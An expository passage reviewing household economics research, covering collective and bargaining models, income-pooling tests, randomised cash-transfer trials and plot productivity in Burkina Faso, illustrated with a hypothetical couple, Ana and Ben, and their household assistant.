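Researchers can estimate each member's share of the household's resources by recording what each person consumes, or by assuming that people keep the same tastes when they move from living alone to living as a couple. Geoffrey Dunbar, Arthur Lewbel and Krishna Pendakur introduced a third method in 2013, which uses a good such as clothing, for which surveys often distinguish between men, women and children. Researchers measure how the fraction of the budget spent on each person's clothes changes as the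 household's total spending grows. If everyone's tastes for clothes respond to their own resources in the same way, these changes are proportional to the members' resource shares. For instance, if the fraction for the man's clothes changes by 10 units, the woman's by 8 and the child's by 6, their estimated shares are 42%, 33% and 25%. The assumption about tastes may be wrong, but the method doesn't assume that whoever has more clothes has more resources.

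Another problem is that Pareto weights depend on how we scale each person's utility function, because utility has no natural unit. Doubling Ana's utility function to 2 ln xA + 4 ln Q doesn't change her preferences, but her weight must then fall from 1/2 to 1/3 for the couple to make the same choice of spending €800 on each parent. If we instead scale both utility functions so that the coefficients in each add up to one, the same choice requires a weight of 0.6 for Ana.

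Under transferable utility, the usual scales for measuring each partner's utility make the two weights equal however the couple divides its money. Chiappori and Mazzocco therefore warn against using the weights to measure power. If the scales are fixed, a rise in Ana's weight still moves the couple towards what she prefers, so economists can study changes in influence more safely than levels.

### Altruism and influence

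So far Ana and Ben have cared about the child but not about each other. Now let Ben also care about Ana's welfare, two-thirds as much as he cares about his own, so that he wants to maximise uB + ⅔uA. Ana still cares only about uA. If her weight in the couple's decisions is 0.25, they maximise

0.25uA + 0.75(uB + ⅔uA) = 0.75uA + 0.75uB

The couple therefore makes the same choices as one with equal weights and no such feelings. They spend €800 each on Ana and Ben and €2,400 on the child, although Ben's weight is three times Ana's. Even if Ben made every decision himself, he would spend €667 on Ana, €1,000 on himself and €2,333 on the child.

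In this example we know how much Ben cares about Ana, but an economist who saw only the couple's spending would not. Jayachandran and Voena note that when people care about each other, the weight economists infer from spending reflects both a woman's influence and how much others care about her. If a reform raises spending on Ana, it may have given her more say or made Ben more generous. Similarly, an assistant that learns from the couple's orders and sees equal spending on both cannot tell whether Ana could insist on €800 or gets it only as long as Ben wants her to have it.

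Altruism also rules out some unequal choices. Ben would gladly give Ana some of his money if a plan spent only €100 on her and gave him the rest of the private money, so that plan would be inefficient. Cherchye and colleagues explain that economists can often recover how a caring couple divides its money and time, but not how much each partner benefits from the other's welfare.

### How unequal households are

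Surveys that record individual spending show that couples divide it very differently. In a Belgian survey that the review cites, women's share of the couple's private spending averaged about 35% in the quarter of couples where it was lowest and 61% in the quarter where it was highest. In a Japanese survey from 1993 to 2013, wives' private spending averaged about 37,000 yen a month and husbands' about 78,000. Among Dutch couples with children in 2009, private spending was almost equal, at €303 a month for wives and €311 for husbands. But another €2,307 went on children and other shared goods, and the survey could not show how much each parent valued those.

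Time was less equal among the Dutch couples. Husbands spent about 48 hours a week on paid work and commuting, 9 on childcare and 12 on other domestic work. The figures for wives were 29, 15 and 21. Husbands worked slightly longer in total, but wives did far more of the unpaid work, which a comparison of money alone would not show.

For most countries, economists have to estimate shares with a collective model. The review reports that in one study, 11% of childless American couples fell below the household poverty line, while 15% to 18% of the individuals in such couples were poor, women more often than men. In Bangladesh, women's estimated shares were about 5 percentage points lower than men's, and their poverty rate was about 9 points higher. In Iraq, both gaps were around 4 points.

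The largest differences come from Dunbar, Lewbel and Pendakur's estimates for Malawi. If household members shared resources equally, 91% of people would fall below a poverty line of $2 a day. With the estimated shares, poverty rates were about 60% for men, 85% for women and over 95% for children. The first child received about 20% of the household's resources, and each further child added only 5 to 10 percentage points to the children's total.

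It is harder to say how much of a country's inequality lies within households. Cherchye and colleagues cite a British study by Jeremy Lise and Shannon Seitz, who found that standard household methods understate consumption inequality by about 50%. *Validating the Collective Model of Household Consumption Using Direct Evidence on Sharing* (Bargain, Lacroix and Tiberti, 2018) cites the same study for a smaller figure, with inequality within couples accounting for 10–20% of inequality between individuals. The figures may refer to different measures or years, since Lise and Seitz also found that inequality within households had fallen substantially.

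Bargain and his co-authors tested a collective model using a survey in Bangladesh that recorded what each household member consumed. They compared these records with the shares that the model predicted from more limited data, though they made the task somewhat easier by using the recorded shares of couples without children as a starting point. The model predicted the average division between parents and children well and detected that families favoured boys. It also correctly showed that 40–50% of inequality in private spending lay within households. Clothing gave better predictions than other goods, because adults' tastes for it varied least with the number of children.

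The model was less accurate about the division between husbands and wives, overstating women's poverty and understating men's. The estimates for Malawi rely on similar assumptions about tastes, so the gap they show between adults and children is probably more reliable than the 25-point gap between men and women.

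## Does it matter who controls the income?

In the example of Ana and Ben's budget, moving €1,000 of income from Ben to Ana raised spending on their child by €178. This happened because we assumed that Ana's weight in the couple's decisions equals her share of their income. Since at least 1981, economists have been testing whether real couples behave this way. Most early tests found that a family's spending depends on who receives the money. Most recent randomised trials have not found this, although they were often too small to detect anything except a large effect.

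### His income and hers

The simplest test compares families in which the wife earns more with families in which the husband does. But suppose Ana takes a full-time job, Ben cuts his hours and their total income stays the same. If the family then buys more ready meals, the reason may be that Ana has less time to cook, not that she has gained influence. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, objected to earnings-based tests for this reason. Couples who divide paid work differently probably also have different tastes.

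Most tests use unearned income, such as pensions, rent, interest and government transfers. *Intra-Household Resource Allocation* (Thomas, 1990) uses a Brazilian survey from 1974–75 that asked each person about these sources separately. The survey also recorded what each household ate over seven days, its members' heights and weights, and how many of each woman's children were still alive. Thomas limited his main analysis to more than 25,000 urban households. The survey credited all income from farms and other rural businesses to the head of the household, so it probably understated what rural women received.

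The table converts his estimates into the effect of an extra 10,000 cruzeiros of unearned income a year, about a third of the average household's total income. The last column shows how often chance would produce a gap this large if mothers' and fathers' income had the same effect.

| Outcome | Extra income for the mother | Extra income for the father | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
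| Calories per person | +0.5% | +0.1% | 10% |
| Protein per person | +1.2% | +0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Children born per woman | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.1% |
| Share of children surviving | +0.44 points | +0.02 points | 0.2% |
| Children's weight for their height | +0.32% | +0.04% | 0.2% |
| Children's height for their age | +0.11% | +0.03% | 14% |

A mother's income had between 4 and 18 times the effect of a father's, depending on the outcome. The ratio was 18 for child survival, partly because the father's effect was close to zero. Even the mother's effect was small in absolute terms. Income in her hands equal to a third of the average household's income was associated with a rise of less than half a percentage point in the share of children who survived, which averaged 86%. Thomas also found that mothers directed resources towards their daughters' nutrition and fathers towards their sons'.

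Unearned income is an imperfect solution because people choose how much to save and a pension usually reflects past work. A mother with a pension may differ from other mothers in ways that also affect her children's health. Thomas therefore repeated the tests using only income from property and financial assets, which 5% of women and 12% of men reported. Mothers' income still raised calorie and protein intake more than fathers' income did, but he found no significant difference for the other four outcomes.

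People may also misreport what they receive. If men's reports were less accurate than women's, random errors would make fathers' income look less important than it was, even in families that pooled everything. Thomas tested this explanation by comparing the ratio of the mother's effect to the father's across outcomes. The ratio should be the same for each outcome, because such errors would shrink all the effects of fathers' income by the same proportion. The ratios were about 7 for both calories and protein, 8 for births and 18 for survival, and 8 for weight and 4 for height, but the estimates were too imprecise to reject equal ratios within any of these pairs. His results are therefore consistent both with mothers caring more than fathers about all of these outcomes and with families pooling their income but fathers reporting theirs less accurately.

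The kind of income may matter as well as the recipient. Lancaster and Ray (2000), in *Tests of Income Pooling on Household Budget Data*, studied 8,106 Australian households surveyed in 1993–94 and separated pensions from interest, investment income and rent. When women had more investment income, the household spent a larger share of its budget on food and a smaller share on housing, while men's investment income had the opposite effects. But pensions and investment income also had different effects on several items, notably housing, even when both went to people of the same sex. This may be because different people received them, such as a grandfather the pension and a father the interest, or because people spend pensions differently. The second explanation would make the Brazilian results harder to interpret, because pensions and social security made up about 70% of women's unearned income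 there and less than half of men's. Lancaster and Ray found that Australian households pooled income for some items and not for others.

The evidence was mixed from the start. Thomas cites a 1981 American study by Marjorie McElroy and Mary Jean Horney, who could not reject the hypothesis that husbands' and wives' unearned income had the same effect on working hours. He also cites Paul Schultz's research in Thailand, which found that women with more unearned income tended to have more children. Brazilian women with more unearned income had fewer. If women's money has opposite effects in two countries, economists cannot assume they know in advance what women would do with more influence.

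### When a government changes the recipient

In the late 1970s, the British government moved a substantial child allowance from fathers' pay to mothers. Families had not chosen the change, so it gave economists a better test than savings or pensions did. Using a national survey of household spending, Lundberg and colleagues found that families spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's after the change. Jayachandran and Voena describe this paper as probably the most influential on whether mothers' income benefits children more than fathers' income does.

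The study's main weakness is that it compares two periods. If more women were taking office jobs in those years, spending on women's clothes could have risen without the reform. Childless couples are a useful comparison because they received no child allowance under either system. A later analysis of a wide range of goods found no similar shift among them, which makes a general trend in clothing a less likely explanation. Its results also suggest that mothers and children gained at fathers' expense. But a separate payment for children is easier to notice than a slightly larger pay packet, and either parent might have spent it on the children for that reason.

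Esther Duflo (2003) studied old-age pensions in South African households where grandparents lived with children. When a grandmother received a pension, girls gained weight relative to their height but boys did not. Pensions for grandfathers did not seem to help girls or boys. Jayachandran and Voena caution that the estimates were not always precise enough to establish a difference between grandmothers and grandfathers, or between girls and boys. They also cite later evidence that people move in or out when someone in the household begins to receive a pension. If well-nourished granddaughters moved in with grandmothers who had pensions, the average weight of girls in those homes would rise even if no girl had gained weight.

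Mexico's PROGRESA programme, which paid poor families on certain conditions, sent the money to mothers from the beginning, partly because of economists' research. Orazio Attanasio and Valérie Lechene found in 2002 that the programme reduced the number of decisions men made alone and increased investment in children. Other researchers found that families also spent more on livestock and ate a better diet. The programme included a randomised experiment, but it did not vary which parent received the money. Families in the programme therefore became richer at the same time as the mother's share of their income rose.

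To separate the effect of the mother's control from the effect of the extra money, economists had to estimate what the family would have done with the same amount from another source. Suppose a mother receives 100 pesos and the family spends 30 pesos more on its children. If an extra 100 pesos normally raises that spending by 20, the mother's influence accounts for the other 10. If it normally raises spending by 28, her influence accounts for only 2. The reliability of the conclusion therefore depends on how accurately economists estimate the way families spend other income.

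### Drawing lots for the recipient

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems. Researchers find couples in which either spouse could receive a grant and draw lots to decide who gets it. On average, the families in both groups receive the same amount of money and differ only in who received it. Jayachandran and Voena report that these trials have produced much more mixed results than the early studies, and that many found no difference.

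In Morocco, Najy Benhassine and colleagues (2015) tested cash payments that aimed to improve children's education. The payments had almost the same effect on schooling whether the mother or the father received them. But the mothers may not have controlled the money. Only a third of them collected it alone, compared with 70% of the fathers, and the other mothers usually came with their husband or another relative.

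Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro (2016) studied large, unconditional grants in rural Kenya. They found that whether the husband or the wife received the grant made little difference to the family's spending, assets or businesses, or to the children's health and education. But when the wife received it, attitudes to domestic violence and to women's roles improved, and the couple's average stress fell. A later analysis found that the grants reduced domestic violence by about as much when they went to husbands as when they went to wives. Haushofer and Shapiro did not measure who made the household's decisions.

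The comparison between husbands and wives in Kenya included only 762 households. A trial of this size could reliably detect a difference in children's health and education only if it was at least a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much families normally vary. Jayachandran and Voena give the example of something that 20% of families would buy for their child without a grant, and 32% would buy if the father received one. The trial could detect an additional effect of paying the mother only if at least 44% of families bought it when she received the grant, so her grant would have to raise the share by twice as much as his.

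Suppose spending on children has a standard deviation of €1,100 across families like Ana and Ben's. The same threshold, a quarter of a standard deviation, is then €275, so the trial would probably not detect a difference of €178, even if every couple in it responded as Ana and Ben do.

Trials in other countries also found small or inconsistent differences. In Burkina Faso, Richard Akresh and colleagues compared payments to mothers and fathers and found similar effects on children's schooling. They found weak evidence that payments to fathers did more for children's health, but only in one of two follow-up surveys. Cash crops also yielded more when men received the money. In Bolivia, another team gave families cooked rice and rice seed, and children's growth did not depend on which parent received them.

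The clearest exception among these trials comes from North Macedonia, where Alex Armand and colleagues (2020) found that households spent more on food when the woman received the cash transfer than when the man did. These households may also have spent less on alcohol and tobacco, but the evidence was only marginally significant.

Tommaso Crosta and colleagues (2024) pooled evidence from trials of unconditional cash transfers, comparing 33 programmes that targeted women with 34 that targeted neither sex. Food consumption rose more in the programmes that targeted women, while the effects on children's health and education were about the same. However, the programmes ran in different settings and were not randomly assigned to target women, so something else about them could explain the difference in food consumption.

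### What a null result can mean

Suppose researchers give €1,000 to the woman in some households like Ana and Ben's and to the man in others, and find that both groups of households spend the same amount on their children. Jayachandran and Voena explain that this result has at least two possible causes. The payment may not have given Ana more influence, for example because Ben took the money. Or she may have gained influence but wanted to spend the same amount on their child as Ben did.

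If Ben took the money, the couple spends as if he had received it. If Ana gained influence, private spending moves from him to her, as in the earlier example where both valued spending on the child equally. A survey that covered only the child's schooling and health would give the same result in both cases. A designer who took that result as evidence that Ana and Ben share one set of preferences would be wrong if Ana had gained influence, and would have no grounds for the conclusion if Ben had taken the money.

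The couple may also have agreed when they married how to share any later gain, and they may keep to that agreement whoever receives the money. Or Ana may have gained some influence, but too little for a small trial to detect.

Positive results depend on assumptions too. Economists often treat a rise in spending on women's clothes as a sign that women have more influence. That inference holds only if women value such spending more than their husbands do, and Jayachandran and Voena point out that some husbands may value it just as much.

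To learn what women do with more influence, an economist must also assume that the payment changed spending only by changing who had influence. Economists call this the exclusion restriction. A pay rise for Ana usually violates it, because it makes the family richer and also gives her a larger share of the income. If the couple then buys better food, we cannot tell how much of the change is due to her influence. Training that helps a woman negotiate with her husband can have the same problem. It may also help her deal with doctors, so her health could improve even if nothing changed at home.

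When researchers randomly choose which spouse receives the money, the trial comes close to satisfying the exclusion restriction, because the family gets the same amount either way. The researchers still need to check whether the spouses' influence in the household changed. Jayachandran and Voena regret that most trials have either not measured this influence directly or found no effect on it.

### Asking who has influence

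Researchers usually measure influence by asking women who makes certain decisions. A widely used set of survey questions covers the woman's own health care, large purchases and visits to her family, and she can answer that she decides, her husband decides or they decide together. Husbands often answer the same questions differently from their wives. Deciding can also be a chore. Jayachandran and Voena give the example of a woman who leaves the cooking to her husband because she is confident that he will make what she likes. She gets what she wants without making the decision, but the survey would record her as having no say. Jayachandran and Voena would rather ask whether a woman's opinion counts when the household buys something expensive, or whether she could make a decision herself if she wanted to.

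Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues (2012) tried a more direct method in rural China. They asked husbands and wives to choose between receiving money sooner and receiving it later, first separately and then together. The closer the joint choices were to one spouse's level of patience, the more weight that spouse had. For example, if the wife scores 10 on a scale of patience, the husband scores 20 and their joint choices score 16, her weight is 0.4 and his is 0.6. On average, wives had 67% as much weight as their husbands, and the husband had more influence in 99% of households. The method assumes that a couple's joint patience is a weighted average of their individual patience, and it covers only one kind of decision.

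In North Macedonia, Ingvild Almås and colleagues (2018) measured how much money a woman would give up so that a small payment went to her instead of her husband. Women named as recipients of the government's cash transfer gave up less. The researchers concluded that these women already had more control over money and so had less need to pay for it. This supports the view that the transfer gave them more influence, and fits the finding that their households spent more on food.

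The same game had different results in India and Myanmar, where many women wanted extra money before they would agree to receive the payment themselves. Some feared how their husbands would react, and others accepted the norm that women should not handle money. A woman may therefore be unwilling to pay for control either because she already has plenty or because she has so little that asking for more seems dangerous.

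### Control over earnings

Erica Field and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when women can keep hold of their wages, using a government programme in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh that guarantees people paid work. They gave women their own bank accounts and had their wages paid straight into them instead of into a household account. The women then did more paid work, both in the programme and elsewhere. Their influence at home also increased, but only in some groups.

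The extra work makes sense if control affects what a person gains from a job. Ana may gain very little from another day's work if her wages go into an account that Ben manages, and she has more reason to take the work if they go into her own. In Côte d'Ivoire, women in a factory also worked more when they could put part of their earnings into a private savings account that restricted withdrawals. The researchers did not examine whether the women gained influence at home, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of protecting their money than for a change in household decisions.

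A trial in Uganda combined control over income with control over property. Kate Ambler and colleagues encouraged couples who grew sugar cane to register some of their plots in the wife's name. The processing company then paid the revenue from those plots into her bank account. Jayachandran and Voena report that the women became more involved in growing the cane and in other household decisions. Since the change included a new account, a formal claim to the plots and some persuasion, we cannot tell which part mattered most.

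In another trial, in the Indian state of Maharashtra, researchers told some couples about a little-known rule that entitled married women to an equal share of their husbands' property. These households then spent more on the woman's own consumption, and the men drank less alcohol. Jayachandran and Voena consider this one of the cleaner tests of women's influence, because the information changed who appeared to own the property without making the couple richer.

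More work for women does not guarantee more control. *Guaranteed Employment in Rural India* (García, 2025) studies the wider effects of India's job guarantee. According to Jayachandran and Voena, the programme reduced women's employment overall, and women's share of household resources fell even as household consumption rose. Trials that offered jobs to women in West Bengal and to refugees in Bangladesh found no effect on women's influence. The West Bengal jobs may have changed so little because they were short-term and could be done at home.

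Capital meant for a woman's business can also end up with her relatives. When researchers reanalyzed trials in Ghana, India and Sri Lanka, they found that women's businesses benefited if nobody else in the household ran a business. If the husband or another relative did, the money often seemed to go into that business instead. In Uganda, family members were less likely to take a woman's loan when the lender sent it to her by mobile phone.

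These results are relevant to Ana and Ben's assistant, which can pay from their joint account. Who earned the money may matter less than who can stop the assistant from spending it. If the assistant moved Ana's wages from her own account to the joint one to simplify the bills, she could lose influence even though the family's total income and her recorded earnings stayed the same.

### Do mothers spend more on children?

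Some of the strongest evidence that women's earnings benefit children comes from changes in demand for labour. Nancy Qian (2008) studied economic reforms in China that increased demand for farm workers. Women had an advantage in growing tea, and men in orchards. Where women could earn more, a larger share of surviving children were girls, and both girls and boys received more schooling. Kaveh Majlesi (2016) found that when Mexican employers wanted more female workers, women gained influence at home, households spent more on children's health, and children became healthier.

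In both studies, better earning opportunities for men had some opposite effects, reducing girls' education in China and worsening children's health in Mexico. Better jobs for either parent make a family richer, so income alone probably wouldn't help children in one case and harm them in the other. A shift in influence could explain the difference, and Majlesi's direct measures of women's influence moved in the expected directions. But neither study compared equal increases in men's and women's income, and changes in jobs may also affect how much time parents have for their children.

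Jayachandran and Voena find it notable that the early studies showed either better outcomes for children when mothers received the income or no difference. Even allowing for weak designs and journals' preference for positive results, they think it unlikely that fathers' income systematically does more for children in the short term. In the 2026 version of their review, they conclude that few individual studies provide strong evidence that mothers invest more in children than fathers do, but that the evidence as a whole suggests it.

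If mothers spend more of the income they control on children, that does not necessarily mean they care more. They may know more about children's health, expect to depend more on their children in old age, or be responsible for buying what children need. Fathers may put money into livestock or a business that raises the family's income later. There is little evidence on the long-term effects of these choices, so more spending on children's health and education this year does not show that the children will be better off as adults.

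### The current verdict on income pooling

If spending on even one item reliably depends on who receives the income, that is enough to reject income pooling. Older tests mostly rejected it, while recent randomised trials generally have not. Jayachandran and Voena conclude that transfers to women have mixed effects on their influence in the household, and that giving women more control over their earnings has clearer benefits.

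The older studies may have exaggerated the difference. Their designs were often weaker, and researchers could concentrate on whichever outcomes gave a positive result. Many researchers who run trials now announce in advance which outcomes they will examine, which makes it harder to leave out a null result. But some of the older studies used much larger surveys, and they sometimes examined lasting changes in income. A new job that a woman expects to keep for years may alter her position in the family more than a single grant would. She may also have a stronger claim to money she earned than to money a programme sent in her name.

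The evidence therefore gives good reason to doubt that households in general pool their income, but it does not show that paying women always changes what a family buys. Suppose one couple in five responds to who receives the money, as Ana and Ben do, and the others do not. The population as a whole does not pool its income, yet moving €1,000 from husband to wife in each couple raises average spending on children by only about €36. A policymaker could reasonably ignore so small an average effect, but an assistant could not if it serves one of the couples who respond.

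Couples can also pool their income without being unitary, and Jayachandran and Voena note that this can happen even when spouses do not cooperate. Suppose Ana and Ben each decide alone how much to pay towards the heating. If €100 of income moves from Ben to Ana, she can pay €100 more and he can pay €100 less. The house is then as warm as before, and each has as much left for other things.

### Which families the evidence covers

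Evidence from rich countries is older and less consistent than evidence from poorer ones. The British reform is nearly half a century old, the Australian survey dates from the 1990s, and the American study found no difference in working hours. Lancaster and Ray also found that pooling between men and women was much less likely among older people than younger ones, so results for pensioners may not apply to Ana and Ben. The randomised comparisons took place in low- and middle-income countries, where women often have less access to divorce, property and bank accounts.

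It is hard to predict how the results would differ in a rich country. A woman who has her own bank account may find it easier to keep a payment, so it should matter more who receives it. But if she also has a good salary, the same payment would change her share of the couple's income much less.

Nearly all of these studies concern husbands and wives. Jayachandran and Voena found very little research on same-sex couples in poorer countries. They suggest that comparing same-sex and opposite-sex couples could help separate the influence of being the main earner from that of expectations about men and women. The South African pension study includes grandparents, but it measures how their income affects children, not how three generations reach decisions. Jayachandran and Voena consider such families particularly understudied. These tests also don't show what would happen if Ana and Ben's 14-year-old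 controlled part of the family's budget, because they include children only as people adults spend money on.

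## Bargaining, hidden money and wasted resources

The collective model does not explain where Pareto weights come from, so we assumed that Ana's weight equalled her share of the couple's income. Bargaining models derive each partner's influence from what that partner would have if the two could not agree. Many of these models also assume that couples bargain without wasting anything. Economists have tested that assumption on farms and in experiments with real money, with conflicting results.

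### Dividing the gains from living together

In the early 1980s, Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown, and separately Marjorie McElroy and Mary Jean Horney, applied the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining to marriage. A partner's threat point, V, is what that partner gets if the two fail to agree. In both of these models, it is the life the person could expect if the marriage ended. In the general version that Jayachandran and Voena present, the couple chooses the affordable option that makes this product as large as possible:

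(uA − VA)^α × (uB − VB)^β

The exponents α and β stand for the partners' bargaining skill. They are equal in the early models, so if Ana and Ben swapped tastes and threat points, they would also swap outcomes.

Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 units of utility to divide if they live together, while apart Ana would have 20 and Ben 40. Living together then gives them 40 extra units in total. If Ana gets x units, she gains x − 20 and Ben gains 60 − x. If they are equally skilled bargainers, the Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of these gains, (x − 20)(60 − x). The gains always add up to 40, so the product is largest when each is 20, which gives Ana 40 units and Ben 60.

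Now suppose Ana's sister moves into a house with a spare flat, where Ana could live cheaply if she left, and Ana's threat point rises to 40. Together, the partners now gain only 20 units by agreeing. Each gets half of that gain on top of their threat point, for a total of 50 each. Ana never moves into the flat and may never mention it. If her threat point rose above 60, the two threat points would add up to more than 100, and no division could persuade both partners to stay.

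Bargaining skill also affects the split. If Ben's exponent were three times Ana's, he would get three-quarters of the original 40 units, and they would end up with 30 and 70. Training in negotiation could therefore raise Ana's share without changing her life outside the marriage. Jayachandran and Voena add that calling this "skill" overlooks social norms that may discourage women from negotiating.

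Nash bargaining leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome, so it is a collective model with an explanation of the weights. It also suggests why families might not pool their income. Money in Ana's name gives her more influence if she could keep it after a separation.

### Threats short of divorce

Who receives a payment during a marriage does not always affect who would receive it after a divorce. Suppose Ana and Ben's child would live with Ana after a divorce, and Ana would receive the child benefit. Paying the benefit to Ana instead of Ben while they are together would not change what either would have after a divorce. If their bargaining power depends on what each would have then, the change should not affect what they buy. Yet British families did seem to spend differently after the government moved a child allowance from fathers to mothers.

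In 1993, Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak proposed the separate spheres model, in which the threat point is an uncooperative marriage. If bargaining failed, the partners would stay together but stop coordinating, and each would pay only for the things that custom makes their responsibility. In the model, the couple still reaches an efficient agreement, and the possibility of an uncooperative marriage affects only the terms.

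Suppose Ana and Ben each have €30 a day. If they stopped cooperating, Ana would pay for the child's activities, C, and Ben would pay for the heating, H. Each of them values a day at

own private spending + 4√C + 4√H

Without cooperation, Ana counts only her own benefit, so she stops spending on activities at €4, where another euro would bring her less than a euro's worth of benefit. Ben does the same with heating and also stops at €4. Each has €26 left and gets €16 worth of benefit from the heating and activities, so each has a threat point of 42. If they cooperate, they count the benefits to both of them and spend €16 on activities and €16 on heating. Their combined value rises from 84 to 92, and with equal bargaining skill they get 46 each.

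If €10 a day of income moves from Ben to Ana, her threat point becomes 52 and his becomes 32, and their agreement gives her 56 and him 36. The house stays as warm and the child does as many activities, but Ana's spending on herself rises from €14 to €24 a day, while Ben's falls from €14 to €4. The prospect of divorce plays no part in this change. Jayachandran and Voena consider this model particularly relevant in poorer countries where few couples separate.

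An assistant can change this kind of threat point without moving any money. If Ana and Ben stopped cooperating, Ana could still set the temperature from her phone, but Ben could not. The heating app could therefore strengthen Ana's position in decisions about holidays or the car, even if she never used it against him.

### Keeping a bargain

So far, Ana and Ben have negotiated as if they had no earlier agreement. But when they moved in together, they may have agreed how to share their money in good years and bad, no matter which of them lost a job. If they can bind themselves to that agreement permanently, economists call this full commitment. Later changes in their threat points then do not affect how they divide their resources, and a new policy can change the balance of power only in couples who have not yet formed.

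With no commitment, the partners renegotiate in every period. Maurizio Mazzocco (2007) and others have studied limited commitment, which falls between full commitment and none. The partners keep to their agreement as long as neither would be better off at their threat point. If Ana would otherwise leave, Ben concedes just enough to keep her, and the new division becomes their agreement from then on.

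The table shows how many of the 100 units Ana gets in each case. Ben's threat point stays at 40, and the couple expects each change in Ana's threat point to last.

| Ana's threat point | Full commitment | Limited commitment | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at the start | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Rises to 35 | 40 | 40 | 47.5 |
| Rises to 45 | 40 | 45 | 52.5 |
| Falls back to 20 | 40 | 45 | 40 |

With limited commitment, the rise in Ana's threat point to 35 changes nothing, because she already gets 40 and has no reason to leave. Ben has to offer more only when her threat point passes 40. She keeps the 45 units even after her threat point falls again.

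Jayachandran and Voena give two reasons why improving a woman's threat point may not matter. Leaving may still be a bad option for her, for example where divorce is heavily stigmatised, or she may already have a very favourable share. This could explain some of the randomised trials in which paying the wife instead of the husband made little difference, since a single grant may improve a woman's threat point without making her willing to leave.

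The effect of a divorce law also depends on what couples expected when they married. Chiappori and Mazzocco mention a House of Lords ruling in 2000 that moved England from separate ownership of assets towards equal division after divorce. The ruling improved the threat point of a wife who had married years earlier, which neither partner had planned for. But a woman who married after the ruling might have started with less influence over everyday decisions, because her husband knew the law would favour her if they divorced. Jayachandran and Voena report this argument from later research by Chiappori and colleagues, and conclude that the same reform could affect new and existing couples very differently.

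### When the contest costs money

The household loses nothing if the partners only bargain over how to divide 100 units, but it can lose resources when their choices also change their threat points, meaning what each would get without an agreement.

Suppose Ana could cut her working hours and take over the childcare that the couple now pays for. They would have 106 units to divide instead of 100. But Ana's career would suffer, and her threat point would fall from 20 to 10. Under Nash bargaining she would then get 38 units and Ben 68. She has 40 now, so she keeps her hours, and the household forgoes 6 units. Ben would promise her 43 units if she agreed, but after a few years of part-time work she might have no way to hold him to that promise.

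In Kaushik Basu's (2006) model, spouses' choices affect their threat points and make bargaining inefficient. According to Jayachandran and Voena, many such models imply that spouses who try to gain more control over resources can leave the household as a whole worse off.

*Decision-Making in Complex Households*, by Rangel and Thomas (2020), describes two farming projects that may have failed for this reason. In the Gambia, a government project tried to help women by raising the productivity of rice, which they traditionally grew. Once rice became a cash crop, men took over growing and marketing it and apparently kept the proceeds. Rice production stayed low. In Tanzania, a programme to improve cotton, which men controlled, fell short because women did not tend the cotton and kept growing maize.

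### Separate plots in Burkina Faso

Losses like these should be easiest to find where spouses control separate resources. In Burkina Faso, household members often farm their own plots, and Christopher Udry (1996) used this arrangement to test whether households divide their resources efficiently. Suppose a couple has ten sacks of manure and puts them all on the husband's field. The tenth sack adds 5 kilograms to his harvest but would add 20 kilograms to his wife's. Moving it would give the household 15 more kilograms of food, which the couple could divide so that both gained. An efficient couple would keep moving sacks until the last one was worth as much in either field. The same is true of labour, seed and water.

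Rangel and Thomas report that Udry and later researchers in Burkina Faso and Senegal found couples far from this point, concluding that reallocating land between husbands and wives would raise a farm household's output by about 20 to 30%. That would be a remarkable loss for families who struggle to grow enough food, but the figure may be too high. If women farmed a tenth of the land and harvested 30% less per hectare than men, bringing their yields up to men's would add only about 3% to total output. With the same yield gap, the gain would reach 20% only if women farmed more than half of the land.

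Rangel and Thomas repeated the comparison with a national survey from 2014, using 4,664 farm households headed by a man and at least one woman. Only about one in twelve of these women owned land. Before any adjustment, women's plots were about 21% more productive than men's. But they were also about half the size, and smaller plots tend to yield more per hectare. Women were also more likely to grow peanuts, which are worth more than millet. After adjusting for size and crop, Rangel and Thomas found that men's plots were 25% more productive. The gap was 27% for plots that people had inherited or held by title, and 36% in households where both a man and a woman had such plots.

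The two economists then used the same method to compare plots belonging to the same person, with data on 1,481 people who had more than one plot. A farmer doesn't have to bargain with anyone over how to divide manure among their own plots, so the method should have found no difference. But the plot that a farmer listed last in the survey yielded 9.2% less than that farmer's other plots, after adjusting for crop and plot characteristics. Taken literally, this would mean that individual farmers waste their own resources. Rangel and Thomas think it more likely that farmers know which plots are better and put more work into them, and that the survey misses some of the differences in quality.

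Earlier research found one such difference in Ghana, where women were more likely than men to farm village land. Farmers risked losing village land if they left it unplanted, so women rested their fields less often, which made the soil less fertile. Their lower yields could reflect insecure land rights as well as poor cooperation with their husbands.

These findings weaken Udry's test but do not explain the whole gap between men and women, because a 9% difference between one farmer's plots is much smaller than 27% or 36%. Rangel and Thomas also report a 60% gap between each farmer's highest- and lowest-yielding plots. That figure is less informative, because picking the best and worst plots after the harvest would produce a large gap even if the plots differed only by luck.

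Rangel and Thomas found no evidence of waste in the survey's data on what the same households consumed. The unitary model failed because who owned the land affected what a household bought. For example, households spent a larger share of their budget on cereals when women owned more land. But couples with no other adults at home passed the tests of the collective model. In larger households, including those with several wives, spending was consistent with efficiency only if more than two people had a say, and the results fitted up to three decision makers.

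Studies of consumption do not all agree. Dauphin and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 500 households in one province of Burkina Faso and found signs of inefficiency. Rangel and Thomas object that the study had no price data and had to use people's earnings as distribution factors. Earnings raise the same problem here as in tests of income pooling.

Efficient consumption would not refute Udry, because tests of consumption take a household's total spending as given and measure only whether its members divide it without waste. A couple could pass such a test even if they had lost part of their harvest by putting most of their manure on the wrong field.

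### Deciding on a child's meals in Nairobi

*Feed the children* (Cherchye, Chiappori and colleagues, 2021) compared cooperative and noncooperative models more directly, using an experiment in two of Nairobi's informal settlements. Its test was based on how much parents spend on something they both value.

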